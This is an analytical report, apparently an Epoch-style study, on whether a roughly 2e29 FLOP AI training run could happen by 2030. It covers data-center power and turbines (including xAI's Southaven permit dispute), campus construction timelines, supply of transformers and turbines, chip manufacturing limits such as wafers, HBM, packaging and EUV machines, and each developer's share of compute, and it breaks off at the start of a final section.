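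Backup power matters less for training than for serving users. Many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99% availability and have no backup generators. With 99% availability, a 200-day run would lose two days, plus whatever work each failure destroyed. The greater danger for an off-grid campus is rapid swings in demand, which happen because the chips work in step. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them.

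### The Colossus turbines

xAI, now part of SpaceX, made on-site gas power famous with its two Colossus campuses in Memphis, Tennessee. It rented many of its turbines, which avoided the wait for new ones. A 16 MW unit arrives by truck and can be running within weeks. The company bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had about 200 MW of cooling in place by late August, progress that SemiAnalysis says took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

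Shelby County, Tennessee, issued the permit for the turbines at xAI's Colossus 1. For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would need no air permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By the end of July, xAI had 69.

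The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. The NAACP said the 27 turbines covered by its complaint, with a capacity of 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a full federal review. The Justice Department and Mississippi's governor asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's request on October 19 and xAI's on October 30, Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Brown ruled that the plant is not a "mobile source" under federal rules and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. The case continues.

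Fines alone would be unlikely to deter a developer. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, a full year of fines would total about $1.2 billion. The turbines could run roughly 300 MW of computing, which rents for $3 billion to $4 billion a year. The plaintiffs have also asked for an order to switch the turbines off, which would hurt a developer far more.

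xAI has meanwhile started to replace the temporary fleet. It agreed with the state to remove all 69 turbines, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, and had shut down 11 by the end of August. In March Mississippi's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW, and it upheld that permit after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). The permanent plant is too small for Colossus 2 even at its present size, so the campus will need other sources of power as well.

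Local opposition has not stopped the campus, but it has made the approach harder to repeat. Southaven residents have filed a separate suit over the noise. Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the NAACP, is working on more than 70 legal matters involving data centers, according to its article *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*. A federal rule from January 2026 confirmed that turbines of this size must meet emission standards even if portable. Reciprocating engines can still run without a permit for up to 12 months in some places, which gives developers in a hurry another reason to choose them.

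## How long a gigawatt campus takes to build

A 200-day training run that ends in December 2030 has to start in June, on a campus that is already operating. The developers of the next large Stargate campuses, which will serve OpenAI, have allowed about three years to build each one. At that pace, construction of a new campus for the 2030 run must start by mid-2027.

### From empty land to the first run

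A developer first secures the land, often through an option to buy that it can abandon if the utility or the local government rejects the project. It then gets zoning and environmental permits, after which contractors can level the ground, pour foundations, put up a steel frame and close the roof. Electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling equipment, and technicians bring in the racks of chips and connect them with fiber. Engineers must test everything at full load before a training run can begin.

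Within one building these steps must happen in order, because crews can't install servers until the roof is on or test them until there is power. Much of the other work can overlap. The developer can order transformers before it owns the land, and crews can build the power plant and a second data hall while others finish the first. The project therefore takes as long as its slowest chain of steps, which may be the buildings, the equipment or the grid connection.

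Vantage, a data center developer, began work on a ten-building Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in the third quarter of 2025. Crews were roofing the first building by mid-April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and Vantage plans to hand it over to the tenant late in the year, about 15 months after work began. That fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, if cooling and power are in place. Epoch AI does not expect the full 2 GW until the end of 2028, so most of the schedule goes into repeating the work in the other nine buildings.

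### Abilene and Colossus 2

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Two campuses that have already passed a gigawatt of total power show the reason for much of this difference.

| Milestone | Stargate Abilene | Colossus 2 |
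|---|---|---|
| Start | Construction on open land, spring 2024 | Purchase of a warehouse, March 2025 |
| About 200 MW of cooling | 15 months | Under 6 months |
| About 1.1 GW of total power | At most 30 months | 15 months |

xAI bought a building that already had a roof, which removed the first half of the usual schedule, and rented turbines for power. Crusoe started Abilene from bare ground and had four of its eight buildings running after about 23 months. These intervals are approximate. By the time Epoch AI's data show a campus passing 1 GW, the true figure may be 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

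Meta also saved time in New Albany, Ohio, by using large tents. Its first five buildings there took two to three years each. It then started five tents between April and June of one year, and satellite images showed all five standing within months, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A tent shortens only the work on the shell, so the electrical equipment becomes more likely to delay the project.

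The two campuses have grown at similar speeds since opening. Colossus 2 went from 946 MW of IT power in June 2026 to 1,246 MW in late November, gaining somewhat less than 60 MW a month. Abilene went from 0.6 GW of total power in April to about 1.15 GW in November. If cooling and power conversion add 40% to Abilene's IT power, the campus gained about 55 MW of IT power a month.

### Transformers and switchgear

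A transformer changes the voltage of electricity using two coils of wire around a steel core. Transmission lines run at hundreds of thousands of volts because carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and loses less energy as heat. A campus on the grid needs large substation transformers to lower the voltage and smaller ones beside the buildings to lower it further. A power plant needs generator step-up transformers to raise the voltage of its output. Switchgear consists of circuit breakers and switches that direct power around the site and isolate a faulty circuit before the fault spreads.

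The average wait for a transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. The energy research firm's *Making the connection* (2025) reported average waits in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for large power transformers, 143 for step-up units and 44 for switchgear. By May 2026, some buyers of high-capacity transformers were waiting as long as four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026). The four-year figure is the top of a range, so it does not prove that the typical wait has grown.

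If equipment takes 128 weeks to arrive, it must be ordered by the end of 2027 for a campus to be complete by June 2030, and that leaves no time for installation. If the wait is four years, the deadline for ordering was June 2026.

Demand for transformers has grown much faster than manufacturing capacity. Between 2019 and 2025, demand rose 274% for step-up transformers and 116% for substation units, and Wood Mackenzie estimated that the US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. Their price has risen 77% since 2019. Manufacturers cannot mass-produce large transformers because they design each one for a particular project and test it individually, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. For years, low margins also gave companies little reason to add capacity, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that margins on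 power transformers have since increased fourfold.

New factories are on the way. The transformer projects below come from Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, and the turbine figures come from GE Vernova (2026), an American maker of turbines and grid equipment.

| Manufacturer | Project | Investment | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | Large transformers, North Carolina | $150 million | Early 2027 |
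| Eaton | Three-phase transformers, South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | Large transformers, Virginia | $457 million | 2028 |
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines: 24 GW a year, up from 20 GW | Not stated | 2028 |
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines: 30 GW a year | Not stated | 2030 |

Hitachi Energy is also spending CA$270 million to nearly triple its output of large transformers in Quebec. The plants due in 2027 and 2028 could supply a campus for a 2030 run, but only if they reach full production quickly. Even then, their output may already be sold to other customers. GE Vernova's electrification business, which makes transformers and switchgear, had a $42.2 billion equipment backlog in October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, according to *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026). That is nearly three years of the division's sales at the current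 rate.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no transformer shortage. Tarver says that a standard substation transformer of any voltage class can arrive 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. A broker has an interest in saying this, and the figure excludes design time. But the claim matters for AI developers, who may be more willing than utilities to try an unfamiliar factory. Developers would have more freedom with equipment inside the campus, because a substation connected to the grid still has to meet the utility's standards.

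### Gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the expanding gas to spin blades that drive a generator. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the largest turbines. Few foundries can cast blades that survive the extreme heat, which is one reason production rises slowly.

GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 62 GW of gas turbines in September 2025 and 116 GW in June 2026. It expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, up from about 47 GW at the start of 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). If production rises steadily between the company's targets, delivering 130 GW will take until late 2031. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was already taking reservations for 2031.

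Siemens Energy had firm orders for about 60 GW of gas turbines in March 2026 and expected firm orders and reservations to total 90 to 100 GW by September. In June it had no free slots until fiscal 2028, and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Few are likely to remain, although some buyers may give up reservations that they have not yet turned into firm orders.

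Both companies could probably expand faster. GE Vernova doubled its authorization to buy back shares to $20 billion in October, and Siemens Energy announced an additional program of up to €9 billion in November, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). By comparison, manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new transformer capacity in North America since 2023. Turbine makers have reason to be cautious, because a boom in US gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories. They also benefit from scarcity. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025.

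### Permits, neighbors and workers

In most of the United States, city or county officials decide what a landowner may build. A data center on farmland usually needs a zoning change, which elected officials vote on after a public hearing. Environmental agencies look separately at wetlands, protected species, water and air. If a site raises none of these problems and the state wants the project, approval can be very fast. Work on Amazon's campuses in Mississippi began only weeks after the proposal went to state lawmakers, according to the consultancy MMCG Invest. The land had no protected wetlands or species, so Amazon did not need a major environmental study.

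Other communities have opposed data centers. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future ones, although some land there has been cleared for a small Stargate site. Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, opposed a 1.4 GW Stargate campus, but its developer was laying foundations by March 2026. Opponents can win concessions without stopping a project. Because of public concern about water use, at least six of the seven Stargate sites will use closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water.

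Epoch AI estimates that the Shackelford campus will need about 2 GW to run 1.4 GW of IT equipment, partly because of its cooling system and partly because of the Texas heat. If the overhead were 20%, the same 2 GW would run nearly 1.7 GW of equipment, so a training run could be about a fifth larger.

A ban in one town matters little to a developer who has not yet chosen a site. It matters more to one whose campus depends on expansion, because the largest campuses grow over several years and a new council could refuse the later buildings.

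Labor is harder to import than equipment. MMCG Invest puts the peak workforce for Amazon's Mississippi project at about 6,000. Cleanview counts more than 70 proposed gigawatt-scale data centers in the United States. If half were built at the same time with workforces that size, they would employ about 210,000 workers. They will not all reach their peak together, but they compete for electricians with factories, power plants and one another. An electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so most people who start now will qualify too late to work on a campus for a 2030 run. Developers can pay crews to travel, or reduce on-site work by having suppliers assemble electrical rooms in factories.

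Despite these pressures, construction sped up in 2025. SynMax, a company that sells satellite-based tracking, reports in its blog post *Data center construction trends* that the median project came online five months sooner than before. It also finds that very large campuses are no longer more likely to be delayed than midsize ones.

### Delayed and canceled projects

Some large projects have stalled or changed hands. Fermi America went public in October 2025 on plans for a giant campus in Amarillo, Texas, and began clearing land the same month. By February 2026 it had paused construction. The company had planned to finish its first million square feet in April, but satellite images from that month showed the site essentially unchanged.

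OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then joined Crusoe to develop a 900 MW site next door. As a result, about 2 GW is split between two customers, and neither can use all of it for a single training run unless the other agrees.

Late equipment often causes problems in the wider power industry. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes utilities and developers having to reserve factory slots further and further ahead, which causes delays and cancellations. Oracle's New Mexico campus instead had problems with its pipeline and air permits.

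Even if only a quarter of Cleanview's 70 campuses reached full size, in line with Uptime Institute's forecast, that would leave 17 or 18, and a single run needs only one. A high cancellation rate is therefore weak evidence of how large the largest run can be, unless the cancellations include the few campuses that developers intend to take well beyond 2 GW.

### What the richest buyers can speed up

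A substation transformer rated at 250 MW can supply about 190 MW of computing plus its cooling. That much computing rents for roughly $2 billion a year, so every week without the transformer costs the developer about $40 million, several times the transformer's price. The developer can therefore pay a large premium for an earlier delivery slot, buy another customer's slot, or order a spare before choosing a site. Siemens Energy says that customers already pay more for fast delivery and that prices are especially strong for data centers. Utilities and wind and solar developers gain less from each week saved, so they get pushed back in the queue.

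The quantities are also small compared with world production. A campus with 5.4 GW of IT power, the size that section two's slower growth path reaches in mid-2030, would need 8.6 GW of generators if its developer kept as much spare capacity as OpenAI is installing in Texas. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, so the campus would take less than 8% of a year's supply even if all its generators were turbines. Transformers and turbines are therefore unlikely to limit the size of the largest campus. They will make it more expensive, though, and a developer who orders late may not finish by 2030.

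Construction speed looks like a tighter limit. If Colossus 2 keeps adding 55 MW of IT power a month, it will have about 3.6 GW in mid-2030, or 4.3 to 5.1 GW including cooling and power conversion. If all its chips were 2030 models, it could support a 200-day run of 1.4e29 to 1.7e29 FLOP. Keeping older chips in use would lower that figure. Reaching 5.4 GW of IT power by mid-2030 would require adding about 97 MW a month, nearly twice the recent pace. A new campus that broke ground in mid-2027 and opened its first building 15 months later would have to add more than 250 MW a month to reach the same capacity by then.

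Crews may be able to build more than 55 MW a month. The developers of Abilene and Colossus 2 may have been waiting for chips, power or money, and a campus with more land could have more buildings under construction at once. But doubling the pace would mean finding roughly twice as many workers in one place, or moving much more of their work into factories. For a 2030 run, the easiest campus to enlarge is probably one that already has permits, crews and a gigawatt of capacity.

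## How many AI chips can be made by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about that many to all customers combined. Nvidia alone will sell an estimated 23 million more in 2026, so the industry can grow fast. But every AI chip depends on a few kinds of specialized factory that take years to expand, and the slowest of these to expand limits how fast chip output can grow.

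### From wafer to server

AI chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across. A factory, or fab, builds circuits on each wafer by adding and removing material in thousands of steps. Names such as "5-nanometer" and "3-nanometer" refer to successive generations of this process, each packing circuits more densely than the last. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below. Between 15% and 50% of the logic dies on a wafer, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, fail testing, which leaves dozens of usable dies. TSMC's output depends on its cleanroom space and how many machines it can put there. A new fab takes two to three years to build.

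High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic dies and supplies them with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Patel calculates that one stack of the newest type can move about 2.5 terabytes a second along 13 millimeters of a chip's edge, while ordinary DRAM in the same space would move about 0.1. A chip that relied on ordinary DRAM would be idle much of the time for lack of data. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and almost four times as much in the newest generation (Chiam, Xie and Wang 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis).

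Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks on a base with very fine wiring. Nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. Packaging lines are simpler than fabs and quicker to add, and other companies, including Intel and Amkor, can do similar work. But a failed package is expensive because it wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

The finished chip ships about eight weeks after packaging starts. Manufacturers mount it on a circuit board with CPUs, ordinary memory and networking equipment to make a server. Much of this equipment needs the same supplies as the AI chips. Nvidia's Vera CPU, for example, is a 3-nanometer chip and comes with 1,536 GB of DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor. An analyst on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call said lasers for networking were also scarce, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Epoch AI's component data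 don't cover anything beyond the packaged chip, so there is less evidence on how many servers the industry can assemble.

### From packaging to wafers

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that packaging and HBM were limiting production and that wafers were plentiful. The 2 million H100s expected that year would use about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. Later estimates of component use support that conclusion for 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of each component's world supply that went into AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

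| Component | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

TSMC eased the packaging shortage by nearly doubling its CoWoS capacity during 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month. HBM became scarcer because newer chips carry more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100. Epoch AI infers the four designers' shares of supply from sales and inventories, and the HBM figure for the last quarter is especially sensitive to assumptions about unfinished stock, but the shift in scarcity from packaging towards HBM still looks solid. The four designers used only 10% to 12% of advanced logic wafers over 2025, according to Epoch AI's two estimates.

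By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers were probably the tightest limit. They forecast that AI would use just under 60% of these wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

The jump from 10% to 60% is smaller than it looks because the two sources measure different shares. Epoch AI counts only AI chips, as a share of all wafers from 3 to 5 nanometers. Chiam and colleagues also count CPUs and networking chips, as a share of 3-nanometer wafers alone. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to 3 nanometers at about the same time. TSMC shipped roughly 400,000 wafers at 3 nanometers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, 60% would be 960,000 wafers a year, less than 25% of the world's combined output at 3 and 5 nanometers.

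The shortage is therefore mainly in one process generation, and TSMC can relieve part of it by converting 5-nanometer lines. In 2024, Epoch AI said AI might come to dominate the newest fabs. It pointed out that Apple had taken about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2023 and that Nvidia could outbid phone makers, but it left this out of its main projection.

Wafers are short, and TSMC said in October 2026 that it expects even tighter supply in 2027, 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a chip generation once it reaches its target size, but it has made an exception for 3 nanometers. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) gives start dates for four new fabs: one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, another in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and one in Kumamoto, Japan, in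 2028. Fabs need time to reach full output, so most of the added supply will come in 2028 or later.

TSMC has already greatly increased sales from its existing plants. Its 3-nanometer wafers brought in $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, they made up 33% of wafer revenue, or about $13 billion if wafers are still about 85% of total sales. Higher prices may explain some of that 60% increase, but Patel said in March that TSMC was not raising prices, so output has probably grown a lot too.

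Phone makers could also give up some of their wafers. If a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers planned for phones in 2026 went to AI chips instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, Chiam and colleagues estimate. Those chips would fill about 2 GW of data centers. TSMC is also moving phone chips to its 2-nanometer process, whose capacity it plans to more than double in 2027.

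TSMC sizes its packaging lines to fit the wafers it expects to have, so if it made extra wafers, packaging capacity would run short again unless TSMC expanded that too. Analysts expected CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If it grows steadily, average capacity in 2026 will be almost 60% higher than in 2025.

### Memory

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for several years, so when prices recovered they had nowhere to put new machines. Patel expects few significant new memory fabs before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, the companies are increasing output at existing sites, and Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

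The other way to make more HBM is to make less memory for phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free about 7% of the world's DRAM. In bits, that equals nearly 80% of the HBM the industry needed in 2026. But HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the freed capacity would raise HBM output by only about 27%, or 20% for the newest generation, which takes even more area per bit.

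Even analysts at SemiAnalysis disagree about how far consumer demand will fall. Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall 10% to 15% in 2026 and thought that memory makers had already planned for this. Patel said a day later that smartphone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Cheap phones would account for most of the decline, and they contain less memory than expensive ones, so the memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than sales. TSMC said in October that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, which suggests that memory was still scarce then.

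Price may matter as much as capacity. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to switch production to it. By early 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that it was about as profitable as HBM, or more so. AI companies will therefore probably have to pay more for HBM in 2027. They can afford to, but memory is already their largest component cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chip components cost $52 billion in 2025, and that memory made up 60% of this.

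### The EUV ceiling

Patel expects the limit to move to the machines inside the fabs by 2028 or 2029. Lithography machines print circuit patterns by shining light through a stencil onto a coated wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that can print with it in volume. Patel calculates a ceiling on world chip production from the supply of these machines.

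A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers need far fewer passes each but bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

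2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines, each working for a year. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of these machines at the start of 2026. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to reach about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 machines, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

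| Assumption changed | AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 GW |
| AI gets half of all EUV exposures | 100 GW |
| Machines average 100 wafers an hour | 270 GW |
| ASML raises output 30% in 2027 and again in 2028, then holds it there | 225 GW |
| Only machines delivered by the end of 2028 count | 145 GW |

The share going to AI is the biggest uncertainty. Patel does not expect AI to get everything, and consumer devices still used more than half of all memory in early 2026. But if AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers reaches 86% in 2027, AI could plausibly use half of all exposures by 2030.

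The throughput figure is probably too low for 2030 because Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the machines. The power of their light source is due to rise from 500 to 1,000 watts, which shortens exposures. Newer chips may offset some of the gain by using EUV for more of their layers.

Epoch AI's wafer counts allow a rough check on the calculation. Manufacturers worldwide shipped about 1.1 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometers in the last quarter of 2025. Even if each needed 20 exposures, which is probably too many for the 5-nanometer wafers, they would have occupied only about 150 machines at Patel's rate. Memory and newer chips used some of the other 100 to 150 machines, but the figures fit Patel's view that the industry is, for now, short of fabs to house the machines rather than the machines themselves.

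Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, which is not certain because ASML also makes older types, output would reach 118 a year in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. Even that would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026), and ASML is studying a further expansion. Customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

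Producing machines faster raises the ceiling only modestly because most of the machines running in 2030 either exist already or will come from capacity that ASML has planned. It also takes time to have an effect. ASML needs many months to build each machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it. The logic dies then need about 16 weeks to become finished chips. For a run that starts in mid-2030, machines delivered after early 2029 will contribute little, so 145 GW is a better guide than 200 GW.

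Paying more should do less to increase the supply of these machines than it does for power plants. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion, so buyers could afford to pay double for the machines. But each machine contains about 18 very precise mirrors and lenses from Carl Zeiss, and Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people there do this work. Zeiss and other suppliers have not planned for the demand that AI companies describe, and they cannot train specialists quickly.

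The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, suggested avoiding EUV by making AI chips on older 7-nanometer lines. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip, does about 3e14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly a third as many as an H100. Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but that the loss in performance would be larger than the difference in arithmetic speed. A model has to be split across more chips when each is less powerful, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. Older fabs could therefore add some computing for other uses, but they don't look like a good source of chips for the largest training runs.

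DRAM with many layers of cells on one die could ease the limit more, because each EUV exposure would produce far more bits. Chipmakers hope to build it and expect it at the end of the decade or early in the next, probably too late for a 2030 run.

### Sales so far and the outlook for 2030

Epoch AI projected in 2024 that production of AI dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. TSMC's forecast for AI servers implied growth of about 35% after subtracting likely price increases, and the recent expansion of packaging suggested up to 100%. The median estimate was 100 million H100e available for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. At 40% utilization and 8-bit precision, 100 million H100e would take about 130 days to perform 9e29 FLOP.

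Growth in 2025 was at or above the top of that range. The cost of the logic wafers in the four designers' chips rose from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $7.0 billion, and the cost of packaging rose from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion. Epoch AI had expected the world's output of leading-edge wafers to grow by 5% to 20% a year, but its later figures imply that shipments at 3 and 5 nanometers grew by about 53% in 2025. It estimates shipments from revenue by assuming fixed prices, so any price increases would inflate the growth figure, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

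Computing power grows faster than the number of dies because each generation of chips is faster. Annual sales, measured in H100e, have been growing about 2.5x a year. At that rate, about 12 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year, and about 30 million would be sold in 2026. That fits the estimate of 23 million for Nvidia, since Google, Amazon and others also make large numbers of chips.

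The table starts from 30 million H100e in 2026 and applies different growth rates to later years. It assumes that a gigawatt of chips provides 2.4 million H100e, four times as many as a gigawatt of H100s, and takes 55,000 leading-edge logic wafers to make, the figure for Rubin chips.

| Yearly growth after 2026 | Sold in 2029 (H100e) | Power | Wafers | Total sold by end of 2029 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
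| 1.3x | 66 million | 28 GW | 1.5 million | 210 million |
| 1.5x | 100 million | 43 GW | 2.4 million | 260 million |
| 2x | 240 million | 100 GW | 5.6 million | 470 million |
| 2.5x | 470 million | 200 GW | 11 million | 780 million |

The recent growth rate almost certainly cannot continue through 2029. It would require 200 GW of chips that year, more than the EUV machines delivered by the end of 2028 could make even if they made no phone chips. It would also take about 2.5 times as many wafers as the world produced at 3 and 5 nanometers combined in late 2025.

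Doubling every year is possible but would be difficult. AI would need about 70% of all EUV exposures in 2029, and TSMC, whose total capacity has typically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, would have to expand much faster. It seems to intend to, since it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. It is also in talks to run Terafab, a very large fab that Elon Musk wants to build. Patel thinks Musk's companies could put up the building in a year or two but could not quickly learn to make advanced chips, so TSMC's involvement would make the project much more plausible.

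Growth of 1.5x a year looks easier to achieve. It would require 2.4 million wafers in 2029, about a third more than the world's 3-nanometer output in late 2025. The four new fabs and the 2-nanometer process should cover that increase. TSMC has reason not to build far beyond this, because fabs would sit idle if AI spending fell. It has sent staff to check the progress and power supply of American data centers before committing to more capacity.

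The world total therefore seems most likely to reach 260 million to 470 million H100e by the end of 2029. If one developer could use a fifth of them in a single run, it would have about 50 million to 95 million. Epoch AI's median of 100 million now looks slightly optimistic. Its low estimate of 20 million looks too pessimistic, because that is a fifth of only 100 million, and the world total should pass 100 million in 2028 even if sales grow by just 30% a year.

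The main risk of falling below that range is a disruption in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 of its roughly 20 new plants. Without one, the 20 million H100-equivalents needed for a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be only 4% to 8% of the chips sold by 2030.

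## How many chips one run can use, and for how long

At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power each had between 4% and 11% of the world's working AI chips. They needed most of those chips to serve users and run experiments. A run that takes 4% to 8% of all the chips sold by 2030 would therefore be a large commitment even for a developer with a similar share.

### Each developer's share of the world's chips

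Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e of computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long buyers take to install chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

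The table gives newer estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover all the chips a developer uses, including rented ones. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were running.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
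| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100e, calculated from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill. Anthropic's figure deserves more caution because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW.

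At Google and Meta, it is hard to separate the AI lab's chips from the rest of the company's. Google owned about 5 million H100e, probably more than anyone else, but about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers including Anthropic. Meta uses roughly half of its chips for systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Either company could give its lab far more chips without buying any, but it would have to take them from businesses that already make money.

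These shares have probably changed a lot in 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 total. If that multiplies its computing power by three to four, it will end the year with 5 million to 7 million H100e. About 40 million should be running worldwide by then, so OpenAI would have 13% to 17% of the total.

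Developers also rent chips from one another. SpaceX rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and it has agreed to rent another 110,000 chips to Google starting in October.

### How much room is left to grow

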